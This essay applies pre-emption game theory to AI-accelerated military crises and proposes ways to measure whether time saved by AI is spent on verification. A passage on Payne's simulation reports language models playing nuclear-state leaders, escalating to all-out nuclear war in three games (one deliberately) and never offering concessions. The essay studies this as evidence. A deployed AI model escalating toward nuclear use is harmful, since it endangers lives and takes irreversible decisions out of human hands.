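In a game of pre-emption, each player chooses when to act, and acting first brings an advantage. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed such a game in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), in which two firms can buy a technology that gets cheaper over time. Each wants to wait for a lower price, but the first to buy earns more until the other buys too. If one firm plans to buy in June, the other may do better to buy in May, which gives the first firm a reason to buy in April. They stop choosing earlier dates only when going first is worth no more than going second.

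Suppose two rival military staffs are in a crisis, using invented figures. Acting first at minute t is worth t points, because each minute of checking makes a mistake less likely. Acting second is worth 8 points, whenever it happens. A staff with no rival would check until its decision window closed at minute 20. But if it expects a rival to act at minute 20, it does better to act at minute 19, for 19 points instead of 8. Both staffs can reason this way, so each keeps choosing an earlier minute until they reach minute 8, when acting first is also worth 8 points.

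Suppose AI then gives both staffs the same evidence five minutes sooner, so that acting first at minute t is worth t + 5. The race now ends at minute 3, because 3 + 5 = 8. Both staffs are ready to act five minutes earlier than before, with the same amount of evidence. They spend none of the saved time on more checking, so their reinvestment share is zero, although both would have preferred to spend all five minutes that way.

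Better protection would help the rivals more than better software. If it raised the value of acting second from 8 points to 15, the race with AI would last until minute 10, and whoever acted first would have far more evidence.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found that the firms can avoid the race if the gain from going first is small enough. In that case, it is an equilibrium for both to wait until the date that is best for them jointly, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own plan.

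### Waiting or acting early

A game with two choices shows when waiting is stable. Each side can wait until it has verified its information or act early without verifying it. The table gives the result for the side choosing the row.

| | Rival waits | Rival acts early |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0 | −b |
| **Act early** | a − 4 | −4 |

Here 4 is the penalty for acting on unverified information, a is the gain from moving first, and b is the loss from moving second. If the rival waits, acting early is better than waiting only when a is more than 4, and if the rival acts early, only when b is more than 4.

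| Gain from moving first (a) | Loss from moving second (b) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Both wait |
| 2 | 7 | Both wait, or both act early |
| 6 | 7 | Both act early |
| 6 | 3 | One acts early and the other waits |

With a = 2 and b = 3, each side does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. With a = 6 and b = 7, each does better by acting early, so both act and lose 4, when they would have lost nothing if both had waited. Trust wouldn't help, because a side that was certain its rival would wait could still gain 2 by acting early.

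With a = 2 and b = 7, the outcome depends on what each side expects. If both expect the other to wait, they wait and lose nothing. But a side should act early once the chance that its rival will do so is greater than

(4 − a)/(b − a) = 2/5

or 40 per cent. A side that has no idea and assumes even odds would lose 3 on average by acting and 3.5 by waiting, so acting is the safer choice. Two governments that both want to check may therefore both skip the check because neither is sure enough of the other.

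When a = 6 and b = 3, the danger is different. Each side wants to act first, but if it knows its rival has already acted, it does better to finish checking. The two sides together do worst when both act, each hoping the other will hold back.

As b rises, a government will act on weaker fears. With a still at 2, the threshold falls from 40 per cent to 20 per cent if b is 12, and to 10 per cent if b is 22. Schelling's book *The strategy of conflict* describes the effect on a warning system, which can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. Spending more can reduce both errors, but on a fixed budget, reducing one usually increases the other. A government that acts at 10 per cent will miss fewer attacks than one that acts at 40 per cent, but it will respond to more false alarms.

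### How AI changes the game

Faster strikes raise both a and b because the attacker can do more damage before its rival disperses its forces, and the side that waits has less time to save its own. Faster verification lowers b because a side that finishes its checks sooner is exposed for less time.

Which effect is stronger depends on what AI speeds up most. Suppose an attack takes ten minutes from decision to impact and checking a warning takes twelve, so a side that checks first responds two minutes too late. If AI halves both times, that side is still one minute late. If AI instead cuts the attack to five minutes and checking to four, the side can check first and still respond in time. Computers may speed up checking more than weapons, but much of the evidence needed for checking depends on other sensors or people.

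More accurate warning from AI can also leave two rivals worse off if it makes skipping the check attractive. The game has so far fixed the loss from acting unverified at 4. Suppose AI makes the first report accurate enough to cut this loss to 1.5, while a is 2 and b is 3. Each side now gains 0.5 by acting early if its rival waits, and acting early is also better than waiting if the rival acts early. Both therefore act early and lose 1.5 each, whereas with the less accurate report they would have waited and lost nothing.

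The result is worse if leaders wrongly believe the AI is this accurate. Both still act early, but each loses the full 4. Horowitz expects people to be most overconfident in a technology when it is new, then to trust it too little, and then to judge it better as they gain experience. He calls this a notional model, and an early accident could turn people against the technology altogether. If he is right, the race is most dangerous in the first years after armed forces adopt a system.

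### What a secure second strike changes

A country has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces can retaliate after an attack. In the game, such forces lower the country's own b, because waiting no longer risks disarmament. They also lower its rival's a, because a first strike against them would achieve less.

Both sides need such forces. If only one side has them, the other remains vulnerable, and the secure side may still gain a lot by striking first. When both have them, the game can move from a = 6 and b = 7, where both act early, to a = 2 and b = 3, where both wait.

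Schelling argues that concern about surprise attack can favor a treaty that allows more missiles over one that allows fewer, the reverse of the usual case for disarmament. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each attacking missile destroys its target half of the time. If both sides have 200 missiles, an attacker who fires all of them leaves the other side with about 100, barely enough to retaliate. If both have 400, such an attack leaves about 200. The higher limit makes a first strike less tempting, although a war that happened anyway could be more destructive.

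Horowitz argues that the more confident a nuclear state is in its ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, the less reason it has to take dangerous risks with AI. He suggests that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than the United States, where senior officials have sounded unenthusiastic about using AI for core nuclear tasks. Russia has shown interest in nuclear-armed uncrewed submarines and bombers, perhaps because its conventional forces are weaker.

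These examples fit the argument but can't confirm it, because North Korea and Russia are both autocracies. Horowitz also suggests that autocratic rulers may like automation because they distrust their own officers, so the two countries' behaviour can't show whether weak forces or distrust matters more.

AI could also weaken the confidence that keeps states patient. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow stretches of sea might detect passing submarines. Horowitz doubts that this would be enough for a disarming strike. An attacker would have to find all the launchers at once and send their positions to its weapons, and the launchers could move before the weapons arrived. Small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly. Even so, a government might act on an exaggerated fear of being tracked, because its choice depends on its estimate of b.

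Conventional war is another source of pressure. If AI lets an army advance or destroy targets much faster, its opponent may fear losing before leaders can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz says this could push states towards launch on warning or towards giving commanders permission in advance to fire. He also notes a reason for doubt, since nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat. But where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems, an attack on conventional forces could also put nuclear forces at risk, and planning for defeat wouldn't remove that danger.

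### Missile flight times as a limit

*Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* (Ruhl, 2022), a guide for charitable donors, lists faster decision-making as one way military AI could make a great-power or nuclear war more likely. A common objection is that missile flight times, not computing speed, limit the time for nuclear decisions, because faster computers can let a rival decide to attack sooner but can't make its missiles fly faster.

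On this view, a government should respond sooner than the missiles require only if doing so would save more of its forces or make retaliation more effective. A disarming strike would also require enormous preparation, and the government would probably notice some of it beforehand.

The objection is convincing for two countries that are far apart and have well-hidden submarines. It is weaker for neighbours such as India and Pakistan, whose missiles have a much shorter distance to fly. It also doesn't apply to cyberattacks or directed-energy weapons, which can take effect almost at once, so the speed of decisions matters much more in those cases. A fast cyber conflict could spread to slower weapons. If an attack on a computer network disrupted part of a nuclear command system, the victim might think the attacker was preparing a first strike.

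A crisis may also give people more to verify. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) reports that fake audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. It says such clips spread faster than any intelligence service could verify them. It doesn't show that any leader believed the audio, but even a clip that leaders doubt can take up time they need for other checks.

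The race may develop slowly. Paul Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that incentives for speed will eventually push people out of battlefield decisions, but that he expects this to take decades.

### A race measured in milliseconds

Financial markets offer better data on how rivals use extra speed, because exchanges record the time of every trade. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied pairs of assets with closely linked prices. The two prices move together over minutes but not over milliseconds, so when one jumps, a fast trader can profit by buying or selling the other before it catches up. Exchanges handle orders one at a time, so a trader who arrives even slightly later gets nothing.

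For one heavily traded pair, these gaps typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. Traders had become much faster, but the profit from a typical gap had hardly changed, so they kept spending money to be faster than everyone else. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the example of a privately built cable from 2010 that cost $300 million.

Budish and colleagues call the race wasteful and blame the market's design, not the traders. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a fixed interval and then fills them together at a single price. With an auction every second, a trader who is one millisecond faster gains an advantage only when news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction, which happens about one time in a thousand. Traders then have to compete on price. Budish and colleagues suggest an interval of one second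 in the 2013 paper and a tenth of a second in the version published in 2015.

In the two-choice game, a batch auction lowers a. There is almost nothing to gain from being first, so no one needs to be asked to hold back. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish and colleagues write that markets without batch intervals are implicitly designed as if computers were infinitely fast, and that batches would probably make small, sudden crashes less likely.

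The trading data show that faster technology need not leave competitors any more time, even after years of investment. Still, Romero notes that defenders of high-speed trading credit it with making markets more efficient and easier to trade in.

Markets differ from wars in ways that weaken the comparison. A trader who is too slow loses money but can try again, while a government may have only one chance. Traders also race many times a day, so they learn what speed is worth, whereas rival states have to guess. An exchange can impose an auction on everyone, but no authority can make two armies act on the same schedule. An article in Foreign Policy (2018) similarly points out that battlefields have no equivalent of circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly.

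### Wargames and simulated crises

Researchers can't run trials of real crises, so they use games. One appears in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, which the US research organisation RAND published in 2020. Players managed a future military confrontation in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems, which suggests that leaders may sometimes choose to give up time for checking. But a single game can't show how often this would happen, or whether the same players would have escalated without the machines.

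In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated crises with language models instead of people. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. Each turn, each model chose an action without seeing the other's. Payne scored the actions on a scale where 125 meant nuclear signalling, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline.

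The highest level GPT-5.2 reached in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Against other models, it won none of its open-ended games but three-quarters of those with a deadline. Claude's median peak was around 850 with or without a deadline, so a deadline didn't affect every model the same way.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always under a deadline. Gemini chose it deliberately in one case. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, but the game's accident rule, which sometimes escalates a nuclear action at random, turned it into all-out war. The opponent saw the action but not that it was an accident. The rule was built into the simulation, so these cases aren't evidence about real command systems, but they show how a small error becomes more dangerous when both sides are already near the top of the scale.

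The deadlines limited the number of turns but not the time to think. On every turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move and then decided. So the games are better evidence about players who are about to run out of chances than about players who have to rush. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, such as a threat to a regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate a deadline's effect from the rest of the scenario. He thinks the deadline is the more likely explanation, though, because the models behaved consistently across scenarios.

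The rules rewarded escalation as well. The side that took the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. In terms of the two-choice game, Payne had given the players a large value of *a*. This incentive may help explain why no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

Two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for a full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, although one of them slowly lost territory. The same model lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude. This resembles the case with two equilibria, in which restraint works if both sides show it but harms a side that shows it alone.

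The 21 games in Payne's simulation, played with three models that newer versions have since replaced, can't prove that AI systems do not observe the taboo on using nuclear weapons, although Nazir and Imtiaz write that the simulation "proved" this. The results still give armed forces a reason to test any model they use for advice both with and without a deadline, because advice that looks restrained in one setting may be aggressive in the other.

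### Making it safe to wait

Nazir and Imtiaz favour "default-to-delay", a proposal to build nuclear command systems so that an unusual signal automatically slows the process instead of speeding up the alert. This protects a country against its own false alarms. Its effect on a rival depends on the gain from moving first. With a = 2 and b = 7, a rival that knows the other side will wait does better to wait too, but with a = 6 it does better to attack.

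The rival also has to believe in the delay, and it can't see the other side's software. To address this problem, Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on a Cold War agreement between the American and Soviet navies. The two sides would share information about such systems and explain accidents before they led to a wider conflict. He expects it to work best in peacetime, because outsiders can't directly observe how much autonomy a system has. He also notes that states with less secure forces may refuse to rule out automatic nuclear launch, so an agreement banning it could be hardest to reach where it would help most.

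Some leaders may not want to remove the danger of accidental war. Schelling pointed out that this danger rises in a crisis, partly because each side feels more pressure to react quickly when the other might strike first. The danger can deter an aggressor, who can't be sure that events will stay under control. A government that relies on this fear may see accepting a reliable delay as giving up a threat.

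A country that isn't very vulnerable can adopt a delay without an agreement. With a = 2 and b = 3, waiting is its best choice even if it doesn't trust its rival. With b = 7, the same delay is risky, and its leaders may abandon it in a crisis, when a false alarm is most likely to seem real. Vulnerable states may therefore have to protect their forces and communications before they adopt a rule that makes them wait.

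## How to measure where the saved time went

A rule that makes staff wait before an irreversible step is useful only if they spend the wait checking, and published figures rarely show whether they do. Armed forces, for example, report how quickly an AI system produced options, and hospitals report the minutes from a patient's arrival to treatment. To find out where the saved time went, an organisation has to record how long each step takes and compare cases handled with AI to similar cases handled without it.

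### Time-stamping a decision

The first step is to record the clock time of each event that separates one stage from the next. For the thirty-minute levee example, the log would look like this.

| Event | Minute without AI | Minute with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First signal from the gauge | 0 | 0 |
| Fused report ready | 10 | 4 |
| Options shown to the engineers | 16 | 5 |
| Last check finished | 20 | 11 |
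| Commitment | 25 | 16 |
| Last useful moment | 30 | 30 |

Subtracting each time from the next gives the length of each stage. The staff should also log when each check starts and ends, who makes it and what they consult, because people often check while other work continues. Two engineers who examine different gauges during the same three minutes do six minutes of checking but delay the decision by only three.

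Some of these times are hard to establish. If nobody noticed the first signal when it appeared, analysts may have to search the sensor data for it afterwards. The last useful moment is always an estimate. The log should include both what people believed at the time and what analysts concluded later, because an engineer who thinks she has twenty minutes will behave differently from one who knows she has thirty.

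Two fractions then describe where the time went:

reinvestment share = minutes added to verification, challenge and deliberation ÷ minutes saved

earlier-commitment share = minutes by which the commitment moved forward ÷ minutes saved

At the levee, two of the eleven minutes saved went to verification, a reinvestment share of 18 per cent. The decision came nine minutes earlier, which accounts for the other 82 per cent.

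Even the 18 per cent may be too high. If the engineers spent 1.5 of the two extra minutes checking whether the AI had read the gauge correctly, they added only half a minute to their examination of the river, or under 5 per cent of the time saved. The log therefore needs a separate entry for checks that are needed only because of the AI. Some checks, such as a phone call to someone who can see the water, will fit both entries.

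The reinvestment share can fall below zero or rise above 100 per cent. If the engineers with AI had checked for three minutes, one fewer than before, the share would have been −9 per cent. If the AI's output had taken twenty minutes to check, the share would have been 145 per cent, and they would have committed at the last useful moment. When AI saves very little time, a small change in checking time produces a very large percentage, so an organisation should always publish the number of minutes as well. A high share isn't always desirable, because a stroke patient, for example, usually gains more from earlier treatment than from a longer discussion.

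### When the team takes on more cases

Suppose a team works 480 minutes a day and handles 12 cases, each with 30 minutes of preparation and 10 minutes of review. AI then cuts preparation to 6 minutes per case, and the team handles 40 cases a day with 6 minutes of review each.

| Figure | Without AI | With AI | What it is useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases a day | 12 | 40 | Measuring output |
| Total review | 120 minutes | 240 minutes | Planning how many reviewers to employ |
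| Review per case | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | Judging how much attention each decision got |

The team spent 40 per cent less time reviewing each case, 6 minutes instead of 10, even though its total review time doubled. The total rose because the team handled 40 cases instead of 12. For each case, AI saved 24 minutes of preparation and the team also cut 4 minutes of review, so the reinvestment share was −17 per cent. Calculating the share from totals would misleadingly give 100 per cent, because total preparation fell by 120 minutes, from 360 to 240, and total review rose by the same amount.

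The totals are misleading because the extra cases needed preparation too. If the team had kept to 12 cases, AI would have freed 12 × 24 = 288 minutes. The 28 extra cases took 28 × 12 = 336 minutes, which is all of the freed time plus 48 minutes that reviewers used to spend on the original 12.

The team could have kept its ten-minute reviews and handled 30 cases a day instead of 12. If it had stayed at 12, it could have reviewed each case for 34 minutes. For irreversible decisions, review time per case is the measure to use, because a longer review of one case doesn't help the people affected by another.

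Similarly, at the software company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled while their commented reviews stayed flat. The company measured its success by counting merged changes, which doesn't show how many were approved without comment.

### What computer logs miss

Hospitals have long timed work from computer logs, because electronic health records store the time whenever someone opens or edits part of a patient's file. Rule, Melnick and Apathy (2022), in *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, reviewed 102 studies based on such logs. To measure working time, researchers had to decide how long a pause had to be before it counted as a stop in work. One supplier's software stops counting after five seconds without a click or keystroke, while one research team allowed pauses of up to five minutes. If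 a doctor reads a note for three minutes without touching the computer, the first method counts almost none of that time and the second counts all of it.

Logs are therefore weakest at measuring deliberation, because people may think hard without typing. Only eight of the 102 studies reported checking their measures against another source. The studies also measured time per day, per appointment, per patient or by one of eleven other units. As the team example shows, changing the unit can reverse the conclusion.

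Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, used observers to fill some of the gaps in a hospital group's logs, which couldn't show when a doctor entered or left the examination room. The observers timed 101 visits to nine primary-care doctors, and the researchers used those visits to estimate the missing times. The times they then derived from the logs differed from the observers' times by less than 0.8 minutes.

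Researchers used this method to study a display that gathers a patient's diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol data on one screen. Doctors who used it spent about two minutes less on the computer per visit. Visits were also 1.6 to 2.7 minutes shorter, depending on the comparison group, so there is little sign that doctors used the saved time to talk longer with patients. But these estimates are imprecise, and visit length includes waiting time, so some doctors may still have talked longer.

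Observers are expensive, and they can miss work that people finish later. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* combined observation of emergency doctors during their shifts with record logs covering up to 48 hours afterwards. Without the logs, a tool that only moved paperwork to the evening would seem to have saved time.

Another method is to ask people what they did soon after they finish. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues recorded the screens of 21 programmers using an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. Immediately afterwards, the programmers watched their recordings and labelled each segment with one of 12 activities. They spent more time verifying suggestions than on any other activity, an average of 22.4 per cent of the session. But nobody did the tasks without Copilot, so the study can't show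 how long they would have spent checking their own code. The 22.4 per cent is therefore not the share of saved time that they reinvested in checking.

The labels also showed that a common measure of checking, the time between a suggestion's appearance and its acceptance, can miss later checks. Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion and planned to check it afterward. They took an average of 3.25 seconds to accept these suggestions, but the total rose to 15.21 seconds when Mozannar and colleagues included the later checks. A programmer can still delete a line of code after a late check, but a strike or a launch can't be undone, so the log of an irreversible decision has to record which checks ended before the commitment.

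Process-mining software uses time-stamped records to reconstruct the order in which people did things, so it could count how often staff went from options to commitment without a check. It can find only recorded steps, and it has to separate people's steps from those of machines. At the software company, bots made about 38 per cent of the entries in the review records, and He and colleagues had to exclude these before they could time human reviews.

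### Whether anyone really checked

The time a file stays open doesn't show whether the reviewer is reading it carefully, and even time spent working can be a poor guide to what people do. In *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, participants who had been warned that the system made errors spent 121 seconds on one level of information, compared with 234 seconds in the control group. But they clicked slightly more often there, and spent 74 seconds instead of 48 on its detailed pages. Individuals varied widely, so some of these differences may be chance. Still, the 121 seconds alone would make it look as if the warning had made people careless.

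Extra time can also fail to help. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation in which people spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong but were less accurate on those cases than on others.

Planting known errors gives a more direct measure. An organisation mixes some faulty recommendations in with the real ones and counts how many of these errors reviewers catch before they would have committed to the decision. An error noticed afterwards counts as missed. In live work, the software must block every planted recommendation from being carried out, because one that reviewers miss could otherwise lead to a real strike.

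The organisation needs to plant many errors to estimate the reviewers' catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 16 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent. Catching 80 out of 100 narrows the range to 71 to 87 per cent. But reviewers who meet planted errors far more often than real ones may become more alert than usual, which would inflate the measured rate.

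Recording how often people change or reject a recommendation is also useful, but that figure is hard to interpret unless someone knows which recommendations were wrong. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people agreed with 71 per cent of an automated aid's wrong recommendations, even though their overall agreement rate matched the aid's accuracy, at 87 per cent. In 100 cases, they would accept about nine of the 13 wrong recommendations and reject about nine correct ones, so the two kinds of mistake cancel out in the overall figure.

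Reviewers should list the independent sources they consulted. Two screens that show the same gauge count as one source. Records of objections should include who raised each one and what happened next. If staff approve 500 cases without an objection, either the recommendations were excellent or people had stopped challenging them. Planting errors in some recommendations could help show which.

### Making a fair comparison

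People may start checking more or less for reasons unrelated to AI, so measuring AI's effect requires a comparison group. The most reliable method is to decide at random which cases or people get AI, as the MASAI trial did with mammograms. However, when the same people alternate between working with and without an intervention, habits can carry over. Participants in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment kept up their pace once the timers were gone, and the researchers then gave each person in the second experiment only one condition.

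Random assignment also requires many cases. If review times have a standard deviation of eight minutes, researchers need about 63 cases with AI and 63 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a four-minute change. For an equally good chance of detecting a one-minute change, they need about 1,000 of each. A staff that makes a few irreversible decisions a year won't have that many cases.

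If an organisation can't assign AI at random, it can introduce it to different teams at different times, as the Houston stroke hospitals did. The teams still waiting then show what would have happened without AI. It's better if teams don't choose their own start dates. At the software company, developers did choose, and those who started early had already been proposing far more changes than the others. The researchers, He and colleagues, therefore compared each developer with their own earlier months. Even so, the estimated gain from starting to use AI ranged from about 14 to 42 per cent, depending on the statistical method.

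A before-and-after comparison is the easiest to make, but it is also the easiest to get wrong because it can credit a new AI model with changes that were already under way. Researchers tested for this problem by pretending that a model had come out in August 2025. The fake release appeared to raise output as much as real ones did, because developers were using AI more every month anyway.

A change in the mix of cases can be just as misleading. Suppose a team spends five minutes on each of 80 easy cases and twenty minutes on each of 20 hard ones, an average of eight minutes. If software then approves all the easy cases, the average for the cases people still review rises to twenty minutes, although nobody has become more careful and total review time has fallen by half. The average can also mislead in the other direction when people give AI the easy work, as *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute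 to Software Development?* suggests developers may have done with the coding agent Codex. Analysts should therefore compare cases of similar difficulty and count those that no person reviewed.

Whether to adjust for staff cuts depends on why they happened. If a budget crisis removes a third of the reviewers in the month when AI arrives, the shorter reviews will look like an effect of AI in a before-and-after study. But if managers cut the posts because AI made the work faster, the cuts are part of AI's effect, and adjusting for them will hide one of the main uses of the saved time.

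Exercises can cover decisions that are too rare or dangerous for a trial. Organisers can give several crews the same problem, plant errors safely and set the last moment when a decision would still be useful. In DASH-2, organisers compared crews with and without AI on speed, quantity and quality, according to the Air Force's own account. If each crew works on the same problem both with and without AI, it will remember the problem the second time, so half the crews should start with AI and half without. The main weakness of exercises is that participants know no lives are at stake.

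### What armed forces could record and release

For targeting, a military would need timestamps for every proposed target, including those that staff rejected. It would also need the type of target, the AI tools used, the date of each piece of evidence, the number of reviewers on duty and what later assessments found. Software that passes a target from one step to the next could record most of the times automatically.

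Armies could also use recordings of planning sessions to find out where the saved time went. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, want planning software to learn from recordings of staff drawing up courses of action, as well as from annotated maps and after-action reviews. Madison and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Army's research laboratory, also expect AI to free people for jobs such as checking the reliability of data and AI recommendations. The recordings could show whether this happens and how long staff discussed each option.

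A military could publish monthly figures on its reviews of each type of target, after a delay and without revealing locations or methods. The figures should include the median and 10th-percentile review times and the number of targets approved without an independent source, because a few long reviews can raise the average. If reviewers spent 20 seconds on each of 90 targets and 45 minutes on each of ten others, the average would be 4.8 minutes. Outsiders would also need comparable figures from before AI, or from exercises without it, to calculate a reinvestment share. The US Air Force could start by publishing how many minutes DASH crews spent checking with and without AI.

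### How people could game the figures

Once superiors set a target for review time, reviewers can meet it by leaving files open, or by opening several at once so that each minute counts more than once. The overlap is fairly easy to detect, because 20 people working eight-hour shifts can't do more than 160 hours of review a day. It is harder to spot a team that reaches its average by lingering over easy cases, or a manager who raises the reinvestment share by relabelling preparation as verification or understating the time AI saved. A quota for objections would produce trivial ones, and reviewers would soon learn to recognise planted errors if they were all of the same kind.

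He and colleagues checked whether developers at the software company had split their work to raise the count. That should have made each change smaller, but the median size grew from 35 lines to 61. This is weak evidence by itself, because AI may write longer code. The timing is more telling, because the increase came when each developer started using AI, with hardly any when the company announced the target.

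If reviewers use extra review time to look harder, they should catch more planted errors and consult more sources. If recorded review time rises while both counts stay flat, many of the extra minutes are probably idle.

Another safeguard is to ask reviewers to explain a case afterwards. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes this for companies that build advanced AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, and the people responsible would have to explain it without AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. The paper cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, so the prospect of an audit may itself improve reviews.

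An auditor of targeting decisions could ask the reviewer why a site met the criteria, when it was last photographed and what would have led the reviewer to reject it. Interviews about 20 of a day's 1,000 targets, at ten minutes each, would take a little over three hours. The auditor should choose the cases at random and only after the reviews are finished, so that reviewers can't save their effort for the cases they expect to discuss.
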